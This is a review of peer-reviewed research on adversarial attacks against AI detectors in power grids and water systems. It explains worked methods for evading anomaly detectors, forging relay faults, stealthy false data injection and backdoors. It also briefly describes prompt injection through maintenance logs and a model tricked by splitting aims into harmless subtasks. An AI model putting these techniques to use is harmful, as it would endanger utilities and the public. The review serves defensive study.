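# Attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure and national defence: the peer-reviewed evidence of 2023 to 2025

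## How AI systems are attacked, and how the attacks are tested

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot go long without, such as electricity, water, transport and hospitals. Their operators and the armed forces now use machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, to monitor pumps and relays, read road signs, sort medical scans and identify targets in images. This software has a weakness that ordinary programs lack, because an attacker can make it err by changing the data it receives or the data it learned from, without breaking into the computer it runs on.

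The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In their IEEE Access survey *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace the field to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that small changes in wording could get junk mail past a spam filter. Researchers found the same weakness in neural networks about a decade later, and much of the work since then has concerned images.

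### Three risks that often share a name

In December 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) divided the risks of AI to infrastructure into three categories. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of 17 sector risk assessments, gives CISA's wording. In "attacks using AI", AI helps someone plan, automate or enlarge an attack. "Attacks targeting AI systems" manipulate the AI that supports the infrastructure. "Failures in AI design and implementation" can happen without an attacker.

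If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email to a waterworks engineer, the attack belongs in the first category, even if the waterworks owns no AI. If a saboteur falsifies sensor readings so that the plant's AI monitor misses the damage, the attack belongs in the second. A monitor that overlooks a worn bearing because nobody trained it on winter data has failed without being attacked.

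Evidence for one category does not support claims about another, but even specialists mix them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey in Computer Modeling in Engineering & Sciences, that the risks to AI systems "are no longer theoretical". Their example is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers tricked Anthropic's model, Claude, by splitting their aims into harmless-looking subtasks, but the campaign belongs mainly in CISA's first category because they used Claude as a tool against about 30 organisations.

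Attacks on a model also differ from ordinary hacking, such as logging in with a stolen password and switching the monitor off. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy that the US standards agency NIST publishes as AI 100-2, leaves such intrusions to traditional cybersecurity.

### One pump, four attacks

A pumping station might use sensors to report the motor's current and the flow of water, and an anomaly detector to check the readings. The detector is a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when measurements depart from it. The pump's controller and network are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into the system, change it or take something out. Here it includes the sensors, the link that carries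 their readings, the archive of training data and the supplier of the model.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to make the system unusable, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a detector already in use so that the detector gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. At the pumping station, this would usually be false data injection, which means sending falsified measurements to a control or monitoring system. The saboteur would damage the pump and adjust the reported current and flow until no alarm sounds.

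In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data a model learns from so that the finished model makes errors. Vassilev and colleagues explain that industrial detectors offer an unusual opening for this, because operators often retrain them on fresh data as the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who controls a sensor can feed in slightly odd readings during retraining, and the detector will learn them as normal. Crude poisoning worsens the model's overall performance, so routine accuracy checks tend to reveal it. Poisoning that changes the output for only a few chosen inputs is much harder to defend against.

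A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. At the station, the trigger might be a rare combination of valve positions, and the detector would pass every test until the valves were in that combination. Kim and colleagues describe a study that used combinations of actuator states to build a backdoor into an industrial anomaly detector. A backdoor can come from poisoned data or from a pre-trained model, which someone else trained and the user adopts as it is or trains further (fine-tunes).

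In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, an attacker copies the detector. One method is to send the detector many inputs, record its outputs and train a copy on them. Other methods infer the model's workings from the power consumption or electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs it. Kim and colleagues measure success as fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree. The theft itself does not harm the pump, but the attacker can study the copy to prepare an evasion attack.

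Language models can also be attacked through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model will read, so that it follows them instead of its user. If the station's engineers use an assistant that reads maintenance logs, an attacker could try this by placing instructions in the logs.

### The arithmetic of an evasion attack

An attacker who knows the detector's formula need not guess which readings to falsify. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for neural networks, computes the change in one step:

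x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of true readings and x' the falsified list. L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's output is, so the attacker tries to increase it. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes as each reading increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of that rate, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) sets how far each reading moves.

Suppose the detector has learned, in scaled units, that a healthy motor draws a current of 0.3 plus half the flow. It squares the gap between this prediction and the measured current to get a score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.04. After the sabotage, the true readings are a current of 0.80 and a flow of 0.40. The detector predicts a current of 0.50, so the gap is 0.30 and the score is 0.09, which is high enough to raise the alarm.

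The detector should raise an alarm here, so its error grows as the score falls, and we define L as minus the score. The gradient of L is −0.6 for the current and +0.3 for the flow, so the signs are −1 and +1. With ε = 0.08, the attacker lowers the reported current to 0.72 and raises the reported flow to 0.48. The detector now predicts a current of 0.54, which reduces the gap to 0.18 and the score to 0.0324. This score is too low to trigger the alarm, although the damage to the pump is unchanged.

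Stronger methods repeat the step many times. The best known, projected gradient descent, brings the altered readings back within a permitted distance of the true ones after each step.

Real detectors are harder to fool than this one, because most of them look at sequences of readings from many sensors. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review in the journal Sensors by Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), describes what a realistic attack requires for different kinds of model. False readings sent to an anomaly detector must change plausibly from one moment to the next, while those sent to a fault-diagnosis model must stay within the range that the sensor could physically produce. When a model controls the equipment, a test on fixed inputs proves little, because each false reading changes what the plant does and therefore the next true reading.

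### What the attacker knows

The calculation above was a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Few real attackers would have that knowledge, but researchers assume it to find out how badly a system could fail against the best-informed opponent, so a white-box result is best read as a worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internals. Often the attacker can still submit inputs and see the outputs, and can then estimate the gradient from how the outputs change. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a model on a public website, but at a pumping station each failed query could set off the alarm, and an outsider may never see the detector's output. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's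 design but not its learned values.

An attacker who cannot query or inspect a model can still use a transfer attack, which is built on a substitute model and then used against the target. This works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their categories. How well transfer attacks work on industrial detectors is less certain. *FEVA-ICS* (2026), a paper at the ACM Cyber-Physical System Security Workshop, compared transfer attacks, including some made with the fast gradient sign method, with a query-based attack designed for industrial data. The query-based attack did consistently better, but the researchers had developed it themselves, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison.

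### The research so far

The field is large, and only a small part of it concerns infrastructure. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Tekeste and colleagues started from 437 sources and ended with a bibliography of 253. They acknowledge that image classification and language processing shaped their taxonomy.

Kim and colleagues give the fullest count for industrial control systems. They searched on 1 December 2025 for work published from 2017 onwards and selected 101 studies, of which 55 use AI to detect attacks and 46 attack the AI. Of those 46, 20 use evasion, 15 use poisoning and 11 use extraction, which here includes attempts to discover whether a given record was in the training data. About half of the poisoning studies deal with federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model by exchanging updates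 instead of raw data, a different problem from the one facing a single pumping station with its own detector.

Kim and colleagues included only peer-reviewed, open-access papers in English. Much engineering research is behind paywalls, so their count of 46 is a minimum, and including the rest could change the proportions of attack types. Alsaidlani and colleagues searched more widely, finding 5,198 results, but kept only 50 studies. Of those, 28 address attacks and 35 address defences, with some covering both. They conclude that researchers test defences under simplified assumptions about the attacker.

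Coverage is uneven across sectors. *Adversarial machine learning*, a review by Pelekis and colleagues (2025) in Artificial Intelligence Review, examines attacks and defences in four fields: the car industry, digital health care, electric power and energy, and systems that use large language models. Tekeste and colleagues' case studies cover vehicles, medicine, finance, language processing and connected devices. Neither list includes water or the armed forces.

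The same few datasets recur. SWaT and WADI contain recordings from scaled-down water treatment and distribution plants. BATADAL comes from a competition in detecting attacks on a water network, and HAI from a testbed that combines real equipment with simulation. The 40 public datasets that Kim and colleagues list also include MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. An attack's success on these images is little evidence that it would work on data from a pump. Alsaidlani and colleagues name NSL-KDD as a realistic industrial benchmark, although it derives from a 1999 competition on ordinary computer-network traffic.

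The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated effect, which differs from study to study. For poisoning, Kim and colleagues count the altered inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. For evasion, they count the inputs that the model classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. If a detector catches 90 of 100 faults, but only 40 once an attacker has altered the readings, its recall (the share of real attacks or faults it catches) drops from 90% to 40%. The attack success rate is 50%, because ten of the 60 faults missed after the attack had also been missed before it.

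### Levels of test

An attack that succeeds once on a working plant may be more alarming than one that succeeds nine times in ten on a laptop. *Intrusion Detection Datasets for IIoT and ICS* (Termanini, Bourdoucen and colleagues, 2026), another review in *Sensors*, ranks industrial datasets by realism, from pure simulation through physical testbeds to live networks. Extending that ranking to experiments gives five levels of test.

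| Level of test | What the attack acts on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer model of the pump and its detector | Whether real equipment behaves like the model |
| Recorded data | Stored measurements, altered afterwards on a computer | Whether an attacker could insert the changes live, and how the plant would respond |
| Laboratory testbed | Real pumps and controllers in a research facility | The effect of the staff, noise and safeguards of a working plant |
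| Product on sale | A detector, vehicle or service that customers can buy | Whether the customer's other safeguards would stop the attack, and whether anyone would attempt it |
| Incident in the field | A system in use, under attack by a real adversary | Often the method, if the victim withholds details |

The second and third levels are easy to confuse. SWaT's measurements come from a physical testbed, but a researcher who edits the recordings has tested on recorded data, because no water moved in response to the edits. Termanini and colleagues found that 14 of 23 industrial datasets came from physical testbeds, seven from simulations and only two from real operations. They warn that detectors may therefore look better in studies than they would in production.

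For the upper levels, the clearest examples in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy come from outside infrastructure. In a transfer attack on a commercial email filter from Proofpoint, researchers trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it to get past the filter. In the field, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures or videos of others to try to claim unemployment benefits, using methods that don't require computing a model's gradients.

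The level at which an attack is tested is separate from how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attack on a testbed shows that real equipment can be harmed, but not that an attacker could do it without inside information. A black-box attack on recorded data shows that the attacker doesn't need such information, but leaves open whether the attack would harm real equipment.

### What peer review checks

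Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other specialists judge whether the work is new, the method suits the question and the results support the conclusions. They rarely rerun the code, and they do not visit a plant to check whether the assumed attacker could reach its sensors. A peer-reviewed attack may therefore be sound under the paper's assumptions but not work outside the laboratory.

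According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested only against weak attacks and that stronger attacks later broke. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented 13 defences by designing an attack for each.

Peer-reviewed papers also differ in their terminology. *Machine learning security and privacy*, a 2024 review by Paracha, Arshad and colleagues in the EURASIP Journal on Information Security, uses "model inversion" for what NIST calls extraction. It also states that a black-box attacker cannot aim for a specific error. In a transfer attack, however, the attacker can craft an input that causes a chosen error in a substitute model, then try it on the target. Published results probably also overstate how often attacks succeed, because failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones.

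## Power grids: deceiving the detectors that guard relays and grid measurements

When a tree falls across a power line, the short circuit can wreck equipment within seconds. To limit the damage, a protective relay monitors the current on the line, and sometimes the voltage, and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line (called tripping) when the readings look like a fault. This takes a few hundredths of a second, too little time for anyone to check the decision, so false readings can make a relay disconnect a line that has no fault.

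An overcurrent relay trips when the current stays above a set threshold for a set time. A line current differential relay compares the current at its own end of the line, i₁, with the current at the far end, i₂, counting each as positive when it flows into the line. On a healthy line, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other, so i₁ + i₂ is zero. The relay trips when the size of this sum exceeds a limit, which rises with the total current so that small measuring errors under heavy load do not trip it.

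Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, simulated a relay that trips when the sum of two current readings, i₁ and i₂, exceeds a limit. When |i₁| + |i₂| is at most 0.585 kiloamperes, the limit is 0.05 kiloamperes plus a fifth of that total. If a current of 0.2 kiloamperes flows along the line, the readings are +0.2 and −0.2, so their sum is zero and the limit is 0.13. If an attacker reverses the sign of the far reading, the sum becomes 0.4 and the relay trips.

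The far reading is easier to falsify because it travels by fibre or radio through routers and switches, while the near one reaches the relay through copper wires inside the substation. Digital substations also send measurements over an internal network. According to Khaw, Jahromi and colleagues (2024), in *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems*, these messages have to travel unencrypted because they must reach the relays so quickly.

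*Anomaly-Based Detection of Cyberattacks on Line Current Differential Relays* pointed out in 2022 that a differential relay cannot tell a real fault from false readings that imitate one. Researchers therefore propose adding a model trained to recognise real faults. Crudely faked readings exceed the relay's limit, but their waveform does not resemble that of a short circuit. In the design that Saber and colleagues attacked, the model runs only after the relay has picked up a fault, and it blocks the trip if it classifies the readings as an attack.

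### Forging a believable fault

Khaw and colleagues, in Energy and AI, attacked an autoencoder used as an anomaly detector. Its encoder, f, compresses a window of 240 readings of electrical current into a shorter code, and its decoder, g, rebuilds the readings from that code. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar waveforms more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the detector raises an alarm when the rebuilt readings differ greatly from the originals. Genuine faults must be among the familiar waveforms, or the detector would raise a false alarm whenever the relay responded correctly to a fault.

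The attacker needs readings that look familiar to the autoencoder and also trip an overcurrent relay. Khaw and colleagues put both aims into one quantity and had a program make it as small as possible:

‖g(f(x)) − x‖² + max(0, θ − peak(x))

Here x is the list of false readings. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which must fall below the detector's alarm threshold. The right-hand term is a penalty for failing to trip the relay, with θ set at or above the relay's threshold. If θ is 10 and the highest reading is 7, the penalty is 3. Once the highest reading reaches 10, the penalty is zero and the program only has to reduce the reconstruction error. The program starts from an initial waveform, called the seed, and changes it in many small steps, using the gradient as in the pumping-station example.

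The target was D6, a simulated benchmark grid from the IEEE's Power System Relaying Committee (PSRC), in which three substations and four transmission lines connect a power plant to the rest of the system. Khaw and colleagues considered an attacker who either tampers with the current-measuring instruments or their settings, or connects a device to the substation's network, blocks the genuine messages and sends false ones. In both cases they assumed the attacker had white-box knowledge of the autoencoder, as a disgruntled employee or a contractor who had helped install it might.

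The autoencoder detected all the crude versions of both attacks, with no false alarms, but the optimised forgeries evaded it every time. The attacker developed them from a simulated fault on a very different system, a small generator feeding a 2,400-volt network with one large motor. All the attacker knew about the grid itself was that the target, too, was a generator substation.

When the researchers seeded the program with the target's own fault-free readings, scaled up, it lowered the reconstruction error but never produced a successful forgery. A real relay also receives a continuous stream of readings, and the detector can catch the jumps between forged windows laid end to end. Khaw and colleagues solved this by overlapping the windows, with each starting one reading after the last, and averaging the corrections.

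Their 100% success rate applies to one autoencoder on one simulated grid. They do not say how many attempts the rate covers, and other groups cannot easily check it because they keep the data confidential.

### Four networks, four levels of resistance

In a study published in IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid, Saber and colleagues trained classifiers to detect attacks, using examples of both faults and attacks. They simulated a small grid with its own generators (a microgrid), produced 25,560 faults and 23,040 attacks on one differential relay, and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. The attacker could change only the far-end readings. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier labelled it a fault and the relay tripped.

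A multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, missed 99.74% of the altered attacks. It was the only one of the four models to do that badly, although the abstract gives a success rate above 99.7% for "some models". A long short-term memory network, which processes readings in time order, missed about 50%, and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, missed about 35%. A residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between its layers, missed just under 10%. The perceptron's failure matters because earlier papers had proposed that type for these relays. The residual network was also the most accurate before the attack, by a small margin, so an operator choosing it for its resistance would not have lost accuracy in this test.

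The set-up favoured the attacker. The program could take five steps of the fast gradient sign method, each of which could move a far-end reading by half the largest value in the record, as long as the reading stayed within the record's original range. A simple plausibility check might have caught some forgeries with changes this large, but the study did not include one. With steps of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the attack still succeeded against the perceptron about 94% of the time.

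Saber and colleagues test a white-box attack, although they describe it at one point as black-box. Their program uses the gradient of the network under attack and stops when that network makes the desired error. They present the scenario as a worst case.

Khaw and colleagues had dismissed the fast gradient sign method as ineffective against industrial systems. Saber and colleagues' later result only partly contradicts this, because they applied the method's step repeatedly, discarded forgeries that failed to trip the relay, and still failed most of the time against two of the four networks.

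As a defence they tried adversarial training, adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data and training the model further. They report that after ten more passes through the data, all four networks detected the altered attacks much better and still recognised real faults. They show the new detection rates only in a chart, and do not say clearly whether they recomputed the attack against the retrained networks, which turns out to determine how well the defence works.

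They also ran the retrained perceptron on a real-time simulator that emulated the relay. The perceptron raised the alarm within two milliseconds of a forged fault, while the relay needs 25 to 33. The defence is therefore fast enough, but one forged case is little evidence of how strong it is.

### Why consistent lies pass the classical test

A relay guards one line, while a control centre needs a picture of the whole grid. It gets this from state estimation, a calculation that finds the state of the grid that best fits thousands of imperfect readings. In its simplified linear form, the model is

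z = Hx + e

where z lists the readings, x the unknown state and e the measuring errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, given the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The estimate x̂ is the state that makes the residual z − Hx̂ as small as possible in the least-squares sense. If the residual is still large, some reading must be wrong, and the system raises an alarm.

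Suppose a substation feeds two lines. One meter measures the flow on line A, another the flow on line B and a third the total. The state consists of the two true flows, so H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The meters read 31, 20 and 48 megawatts. These readings are slightly inconsistent, since 31 + 20 is 51, not 48. The best fit is 30 on line A and 19 on line B, which leaves residuals of 1, 1 and −1. The residual vector has length √3, or about 1.7, which is below this example's alarm threshold of 3.

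An attacker who adds 15 to the first meter alone produces readings of 46, 20 and 48. The residuals jump to 6, 6 and −6, with a length of about 10.4, and the alarm sounds. If the attacker also adds 15 to the total, the readings become 46, 20 and 63, and the best fit is 45 and 19. The residuals are again 1, 1 and −1, so the alarm does not sound. The control centre now sees 50% more power on line A than the line really carries.

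The same works on any grid. The attacker chooses the error c to plant in the state, here (15, 0), and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate shifts by exactly c, so the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, trace this attack to a 2009 paper by Liu and colleagues. It therefore predates the use of neural networks in this role and needs no AI on either side.

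The attack requires access to meters. With m readings and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct such a vector. That is two of the three meters in the example. On IEEE's standard 14-bus test grid (a bus is a point where lines meet), researchers often assume 54 readings and 13 unknowns, so an attacker needs 42 meters to be guaranteed success. A well-chosen set can be much smaller. To shift the estimated state of a bus connected to the grid by only one line, the attacker need only falsify the flow readings on that line and the power readings at the two buses it joins.

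The attacker must also know H. In the more exact alternating-current model, the false readings also depend on the grid's present state, so the attacker has to track that state as it changes.

### Evading a learned detector as well

Neural networks can detect falsified readings that the residual test misses. For example, a reading of 45 megawatts on line A may be consistent with the other meters even though such a flow has never been recorded at that hour. Researchers therefore train networks on normal and falsified readings and run them alongside the residual test.

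Every vector of the form Hc passes the residual test, so the attacker can search among them for one that the network also classifies as normal. Li and colleagues did this in a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Communications and Networks, correcting each gradient step so that the readings remained consistent with one another. The search has to finish before the next set of readings arrives, which takes two to four seconds in a conventional control system. The error that gets past the network may also not be the one the attacker wanted to introduce.

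Such attacks often succeed in simulation. The preprint *LESSON* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on neural networks that both detect and locate false readings. All four versions of the attack succeeded every time on a 118-bus grid, and the hardest version succeeded more than 60% of the time on grids of 14 and 30 buses.

Attacks appear less effective when the attacker knows less. In *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks* (IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, 2024), Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues compared attackers with full, partial and no knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacks lowered detection rates by 5 to 26% more than ordinary false data did. Attackers with partial or no knowledge had to invent a substitute grid and practise on it, and the additional drop in detection was 3 to 13%.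 These figures measure a fall in detection relative to ordinary attacks, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates above, but they suggest how much the white-box results depend on inside information.

Nawaz, Akhtar and colleagues made a similar complaint in *Generative Adversarial Networks-based False Data Injection* (IEEE Transactions on Power Systems, November 2025). They wrote that most attacks rely on information an outsider could not get, and that researchers often train attacker and defender on the same data or set the alarm threshold too leniently. Their own method learns to imitate a grid's past measurements without needing the grid's layout or line properties, but it does need a long archive of those measurements, which an outsider would have to steal or record.

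### Moving the target, and what it costs

In the April 2025 preprint *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor tested adversarial training against an attacker who could recompute the attack against the retrained network. The network detected none of these attacks on the 14-, 30- or 118-bus grid. Adversarial training may still help against someone who holds an old copy of the detector, but it offers little protection against the well-informed insider whom most of these studies assume.

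They instead keep changing what the attacker needs to know. They use ten slightly different networks that vote, instead of one, and replace the whole set at intervals. They also change the grid itself, using devices on some lines to adjust reactance, which determines how power divides among parallel routes. This changes H, so readings forged to fit the old H no longer fit together, and the residual test can catch them again.

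On the 14-bus grid, with such devices on seven of its 20 lines, Chen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Defence | Adversarial attacks caught | Time to prepare the networks | Rise in generating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks (six adversarially trained), lines unchanged | 94.2% | 3,832 seconds | None |
| Residual test alone, large change in reactance | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| One retrained network, large change in reactance | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
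| Ten networks (none adversarially trained), slightly smaller change | Over 99% | 1,092 seconds | 0.96% |
| Ten networks (one adversarially trained), small change | Over 99% | 1,551 seconds | 0.1% |

The defence raises generating costs because it moves the reactances away from the settings the operator normally uses to make supply as cheap as possible. If the operator keeps the changes up all year, a system that spends $1 billion a year on generation would spend an extra $16 million at 1.6%, or $1 million at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues leave out the cost of buying and maintaining the devices, which they assume the grid already has.

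As the second row of the table shows, a large enough change in reactance lets the old residual test catch over 99% of the attacks without a neural network, so the benefit of adding the networks is a lower cost.

The result above 99% also depends on the attacker having outdated knowledge. In the tests of the moving defence, the attacker knew the old H and the original network but not their replacements, while adversarial training was tested against an attacker with current knowledge. The moving defence is designed to create this gap, so it works only while the operator changes the settings faster than an attacker can learn them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a change every few hours is enough. Such changes would not stop an insider who could read the new settings directly.

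### From a false trip to a blackout

All these attacks require substantial access beforehand. An attacker forging a fault must control a measuring instrument or the network that carries its readings, and the white-box versions also require a copy of the detector. Planting a false state requires control of a coordinated set of meters.

That access to relays is dangerous even when the grid uses no AI. Khaw and colleagues ran the two crude attacks before installing the autoencoder, and both tripped the line. An attacker who evades a working detector can again use the attacks it would have blocked. This leaves the grid no worse off than it would be without the detector, unless the operator had dropped other safeguards in reliance on it.

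Saber and colleagues' detector could create a new danger. It can block a trip, so an attacker who provoked a false alarm during a real short circuit might keep a faulty line connected. Grids normally have backup protection for a relay that fails to act. Saber and colleagues did not test this attack, since they altered only the false faults.

A false state estimate is a step further from physical damage because it opens no circuit breaker by itself. Harm would follow only if operators or automatic controls acted on it, for example by cutting off customers to relieve an overload that did not exist. The experiments on state estimation measure whether the false readings escape detection, but not what happens in the control room afterwards.

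Attackers with this much access may have simpler options than deceiving a detector. In December 2015, intruders in the control systems of Ukraine's grid cut power to more than 230,000 customers. Neither that attack nor the 2025 attack on Polish energy sites depended on deceiving a machine-learning model.

An accident in Chile provides some evidence that one false trip could black out a country. On 25 February 2025, technicians were trying to restore a communication channel used by the differential protection of a 500-kilovolt line. The protection tripped both of the line's circuits, which the grid coordinator said "should not have occurred", according to AméricaEconomía. The national grid went down, and the official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), puts the loss at 11,066 megawatts, 100% of demand. No AI was involved, and Reuters' *Chile Power Outage Plunges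 Capital Into Darkness, Hits Major Copper Mines* (2025) reports that the interior minister dismissed talk of a cyberattack.

A mistaken trip by the kind of relay that Saber and colleagues studied can therefore lead to a national blackout, but in Chile this took unusual conditions. Velar, in *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a conference presentation, notes that the grid was operating to the N−1 criterion, meaning that it should survive the loss of any single element. It lost two circuits at once, both part of a heavily loaded north–south corridor. *Dynamic behaviour and instability during the 2025 Chilean blackout* (2026), a paper for the engineering association CIGRE, adds that the system had low inertia, so its frequency could change quickly after a shock. An attacker would have to trip the right lines together when the grid was similarly vulnerable. Khaw and colleagues tripped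 lines in a four-line test system, and Saber and colleagues tripped a line in a microgrid, but neither team simulated a collapse of the wider grid.

It is also unclear whether any utility runs such a detector. Khaw and colleagues call for robustness tests before "full-scale field implementation", and Saber and colleagues advise utilities that are planning to adopt these models. Neither paper names a utility that has done so. Some may already use one without disclosing it, since utilities have good reason to keep their relay protections secret. Takiddin and colleagues explain that they and most other researchers use simulated data because legal agreements and security rules prevent them from getting real grid data.

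## Water systems: hiding an attack from an anomaly detector

A detector on a protective relay checks a few readings from one substation, whereas a water plant's detector usually receives readings from every tank, pump and valve. An attacker who falsifies one reading at a water plant may therefore leave dozens of true ones that contradict it. In a concealment attack, the attacker disturbs the physical process and tries to prevent an alarm by also altering the readings that reach the detector.

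### From the tank to the control room

A sensor in a tank measures the water level and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the equipment. The PLC follows fixed rules, such as switching on a pump when the level falls below a set height. If the tank and its pump are far apart, one PLC sends the reading to another. All the PLCs also report to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the central computer operators use to monitor the plant. The anomaly detector normally takes its data from the SCADA system.

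The messages between PLCs determine what the pumps do, so an attacker can cause damage by falsifying them. The attacker can hide the damage by also falsifying the messages to the SCADA system, which the operators and the detector rely on.

Several of the studies below attack the same detector, an autoencoder that Taormina and Galelli published in 2018 along with its code. It learns from the readings of a healthy plant and, like the autoencoder on the relays, scores new ones by how badly it rebuilds them. For n readings, the score is

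ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

where each d is the gap between a reading and its rebuilt version. Taormina and Galelli set the alarm threshold so that 99.5% of the scores from normal training data fall below it. To reduce false alarms, the detector averages the score over several consecutive sets of readings before comparing it with the threshold.

### Sixty-five attacks

Most of the evidence on water systems comes from three public datasets: SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. The preprint *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes SWaT. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) in 2020, describes WADI and BATADAL.

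| Dataset | Origin | Readings at each moment | Normal operation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small physical treatment plant in Singapore | 51 | 7 days | 36, over 4 days |
| WADI | Small physical distribution network in Singapore | 82, leaving out the stage that recycles the water | 14 days | 15, over 2 days |
| BATADAL | Simulation of a town's distribution network | 43 | 365 days | 14 |

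That makes 65 attacks in all. Recall on these datasets is usually the share of attack records that the detector flags. Each record covers one moment, so an attack that lasts ten hours counts 60 times as much as one that lasts ten minutes. A recall of 0.68 therefore does not mean that the detector noticed 68% of the attacks.

The attacks in each dataset also tend to resemble one another. In the 2026 preprint *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues sorted the attack periods by how the readings behave. They found mostly repeating patterns in WADI, many frozen readings in SWaT, and slow drifts and oscillations in HAI, a fourth industrial dataset. A detector that does well on one dataset may therefore never have been tested on the kind of disturbance common in another.

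Because there are so few attacks, researchers are tempted to use the same ones for training and testing. Mustafa and colleagues trained models on normal SWaT data plus 112,480 adversarial examples, which they made by altering the same attack records they later used to test the models. They report 95% accuracy in detecting attacks, but this is weak evidence of how well the models would detect new attacks. About 88% of the test records are normal, so a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 88% of the time.

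### Four sensors out of 82

The best-known result in this field is from the 2020 conference paper, in which Erba and colleagues lowered the detector's recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering four of the 82 readings. They compared three methods. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and resends them during the attack, which requires no knowledge of the detector. In their black-box attack, the attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and uses it to make suspicious readings look normal. In their white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the detector and tries out values on it until the score falls below the threshold.

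The table gives the detector's recall after each attack, so lower figures are better for the attacker.

| Method | WADI, all 82 readings | WADI, 30 readings | WADI, 4 readings | BATADAL, 4 of 43 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Replay | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Black-box | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| White-box | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The recall of 0.12 thus comes from an attacker who had a copy of the detector, on the more favourable of the two datasets. The choice of sensors also favoured the attacker, because Erba and colleagues picked, for each attack, the four readings that unrestricted versions of the method had changed most often. A real intruder would more likely get whatever sensors are connected to the PLC they had broken into. With control of a single PLC, the white-box attack still lowered recall to 0.12 on WADI, but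 only to 0.34 on BATADAL. WADI has three PLCs, so one of them may carry a large share of the sensors.

Khaw and colleagues, who work on power grids, reach a very different conclusion about water, arguing that an attacker would have to manipulate most of a plant's sensor readings, which makes such attacks "difficult, if not impossible". The table supports this for replay attacks. Replaying all 82 readings hides the attack almost completely, but replaying only 30 makes an alarm more likely than if the attacker had not tried to hide the attack. This is because the detector has learned how tank levels relate to pump flows, and a partial replay can combine old levels with current flows that do not match them. Erba and colleagues say replay requires about 95% of the readings, although their own figures show some benefit from replaying only four on WADI.

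An attacker who computes the false values does not have this problem, because they can fit each value to the true readings around it. The detector's score is an average, which also helps the attacker. An attack on one pump disturbs the readings near that pump and leaves most of the others normal, so a few large gaps make up most of the score. Once the attacker has reduced those gaps, the average falls below the threshold. The claim by Khaw and colleagues therefore holds for partial replay, but not for an attacker who computes the false values.

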